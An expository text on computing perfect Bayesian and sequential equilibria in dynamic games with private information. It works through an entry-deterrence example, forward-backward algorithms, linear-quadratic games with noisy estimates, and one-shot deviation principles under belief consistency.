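Suppose we test the profile in which high-cost incumbents set a high price and the entrant enters only after a high price. This profile isn't an equilibrium, because a high-cost incumbent gets 0 by setting a high price and 2 − 1 = 1 by imitating a low-cost incumbent. The entrant can't see that the incumbent has changed its rule, so it still takes a low price as proof of low costs and stays out. A program that updates the public belief using the incumbent's new rule would wrongly accept the profile. It would put the probability of high costs at 0.6 after a low price, predict entry, and calculate a payoff of −1 from imitating.

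After such a deviation there are two public beliefs, the correct one and the one the other player still uses. Nayyar and colleagues point out that the deviator's best reply may depend on both, so π alone is no longer an adequate state. But when the players have identical payoffs, the method can find the best joint plan without the assumption.

In the actual equilibrium, a high-cost incumbent imitates with some probability q. After a low price, the probability of high costs is

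0.6q/(0.6q + 0.4).

The entrant is indifferent when this equals 1/2, which gives q = 2/3. The incumbent is indifferent when the entrant enters after a low price with probability 1/2, because imitation is then worth 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0. We need q to calculate the belief, but q depends on how the entrant will respond to that belief.

This is an example of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of strategies and beliefs. Each player's strategy must be optimal given their beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule where it applies. Definitions differ on what they require of beliefs where the rule does not apply. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015) identifies the circular dependence between strategies and beliefs as the main difficulty in computing such equilibria.

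### Forward for beliefs, backward for values

We still calculate values backward from the terminal payoffs, but we calculate beliefs forward from the initial probabilities, updating them as the players act. If beliefs depend on strategies, we can't complete either calculation without the other.

We can still separate them by solving the game for every belief that might arise. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) do this in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, for games in which players see each other's actions and have private types that evolve independently given those actions. Their backward pass finds equilibrium rules for every public belief. Each step is a fixed-point problem, because the rules must be best replies when the next belief is calculated from those same rules. A player considering another action takes this way of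 updating beliefs as given, which avoids the mistake in the entry game. The forward pass then starts from the actual initial belief and picks out the rules and beliefs that apply.

In the entry game, let x be the initial probability that the incumbent has high costs. The backward pass starts with the entrant, who enters if the probability of high costs is above 1/2, stays out if it is below 1/2, and enters half the time if it is exactly 1/2. In period 1, a high-cost incumbent always imitates a low-cost one if x ≤ 1/2 and imitates with probability (1 − x)/x otherwise. The forward pass starts at x = 0.6, so a high-cost incumbent imitates with probability 2/3. The entrant's belief that costs are high then becomes 1/2 after a low price and 1 after a high price.

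The algorithm finds every equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the public belief and the player's current type. Such an equilibrium isn't guaranteed to exist, but *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* proves existence for a subclass of the games it studies. There may also be other perfect Bayesian equilibria, which the algorithm doesn't find.

Another difficulty arises when players see different noisy signals of the same hidden state. Player 1's action depends on player 1's estimate of the state, so player 2 has to estimate that estimate, player 1 has to estimate player 2's estimate of it, and so on without end. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, show that this chain can stop early in their model, because a player's own belief about the state and a suitable public belief are enough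 to describe what the player thinks the others believe.

*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) studies a case with less public information. Two players with opposed payoffs play a linear-quadratic game with random noise in the state. Each player sees only their own noisy measurements and actions. Guan and colleagues assume that each player chooses the action K_i z_i, where z_i is the player's estimate of the state and K_i is a number or matrix that may vary with the date. They also assume that each player takes the other's estimate to be the same as their own, which avoids a chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

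In one dimension, suppose the next state is x + u_1 + u_2 plus noise. Player 1 can't see u_2 = K_2 z_2 and predicts it as K_2 z_1. If e_i = x − z_i is player i's estimation error, player 1's error in predicting the next state is

(1 + K_2)e_1 − K_2 e_2 + noise.

If the two errors and the noise are independent and each has variance 1, this prediction error has variance 2 when K_2 = 0 and 3.5 when K_2 = 0.5. Player 2's strategy therefore affects how much player 1 knows, and player 2 may choose it partly for that reason.

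The algorithm starts with a guess for all the K_i. The forward pass uses them to calculate each player's rule for updating their estimate and how large the errors will be. The backward pass holds these updating rules fixed and calculates values and new K_i, much as in the linear-quadratic games with a known state. The two passes alternate until the results stop changing. In the standard problem with a single decision-maker, one pass of each kind is enough, because the control rule doesn't affect the accuracy of the estimates and the best control rule doesn't depend on how the estimates are made.

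If the passes converge, the result satisfies both recursions. Guan and colleagues show convergence in numerical experiments, including a pursuit game in which the pursuer starts with a wrong estimate of the evader's velocity, but they don't prove that the passes always converge. They call the result an approximate equilibrium. It compares each player's strategy only with other linear strategies of the same form. Linear strategies aren't generally optimal in these games, so a player might still gain by using a more complicated strategy.

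### One-shot deviations with private information

To verify a profile when players have private information, we check each information set, a group of histories that the player who moves can't tell apart. A profile is sequentially rational if no player at any information set expects to gain by changing their strategy from there on, given their beliefs about which history has occurred. In the one-shot check, the player can change their strategy only at that information set.

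If beliefs can be arbitrary, passing the one-shot deviation check doesn't guarantee that a strategy is optimal. Suppose another player has put a coin under a cup, heads up with probability 0.9. Ann can take a payoff of 1 or play on. If she plays on, she learns nothing and then names a side, earning 2 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Ann plans to take the 1, and to name tails if she plays on. Her belief in heads is 0.9 at the first decision, but we set it to 0.1 at the second.

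| Decision | Belief in heads | Payoff from the plan | Payoff from one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: take the 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second: name tails | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Both decisions pass the one-shot check. Yet Ann expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the first decision from playing on and naming heads. Naming heads looks like a mistake when she reaches that choice, so the one-shot check never tests the plan that would help her. Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, give a similar example in which a later change lowers a player's expected payoff from 2 to 0 under the later belief but raises it from 1 to 2 under the earlier one.

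Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth identified a weak consistency condition on beliefs that makes the one-shot check sufficient in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (1992). Watson proves the result in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025) with a similar condition that concerns only one player's successive information sets. From one information set to the next, the player must keep the same plan and, if their belief about the others' strategies makes the next set possible, update that belief by Bayes' rule.

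The probability of reaching the next information set excludes the probabilities of the player's own actions. Ann's second decision is off the path of play only because she plans to take the 1. The other player can't prevent her from reaching it, so Bayes' rule applies and her belief in heads must stay at 0.9. Naming tails then fails the check, because it is worth 0.2 and naming heads is worth 1.8. A definition that requires Bayes' rule only on the path of play would not rule out naming tails.

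The condition lets us undo a deviation's last change, as in games with observed actions, because a change that doesn't raise the player's expected payoff under the later belief doesn't raise it under the earlier one either. If the player believes at the earlier information set that the others' strategies make the later one impossible to reach, the change doesn't affect the expected payoff at the earlier set, so the later belief can be anything. As before, players must also remember their own moves. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* shows that a slightly weaker condition, called updating consistency, is necessary and sufficient for the principle to hold for all possible payoffs.

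Players' beliefs after events that have probability zero under a strategy profile can affect whether that profile is an equilibrium. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example in which three firms decide whether to invest. Each firm that invests gets the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and the others get 0. Firms A and B move first, and C sees only B's choice. Suppose the profile has all three firms invest, but B doesn't.

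If C thinks that A still invested, C expects 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 from investing, and so invests. If C suspects that the same unexpected problem stopped both A and B, C expects −1/2 and doesn't invest. Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in 1982, allows only the first belief, because it treats unexpected actions as independent mistakes. Merotto and Wolitzky's concept allows both. Investing passes the one-shot check under the first belief, and not investing passes it under the second, so a proposed equilibrium should specify beliefs as well as strategies.

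Graf and colleagues use the one-shot principle to compute sequential equilibria. The best-reply conditions at each information set are polynomial equations and inequalities in the action probabilities and beliefs. They also express the independence of mistakes as polynomial equations. The solutions of the resulting finite system are exactly the game's sequential equilibria. Their software solves the system symbolically, so it also works for families of games where some payoffs or chance probabilities are left as unknowns.
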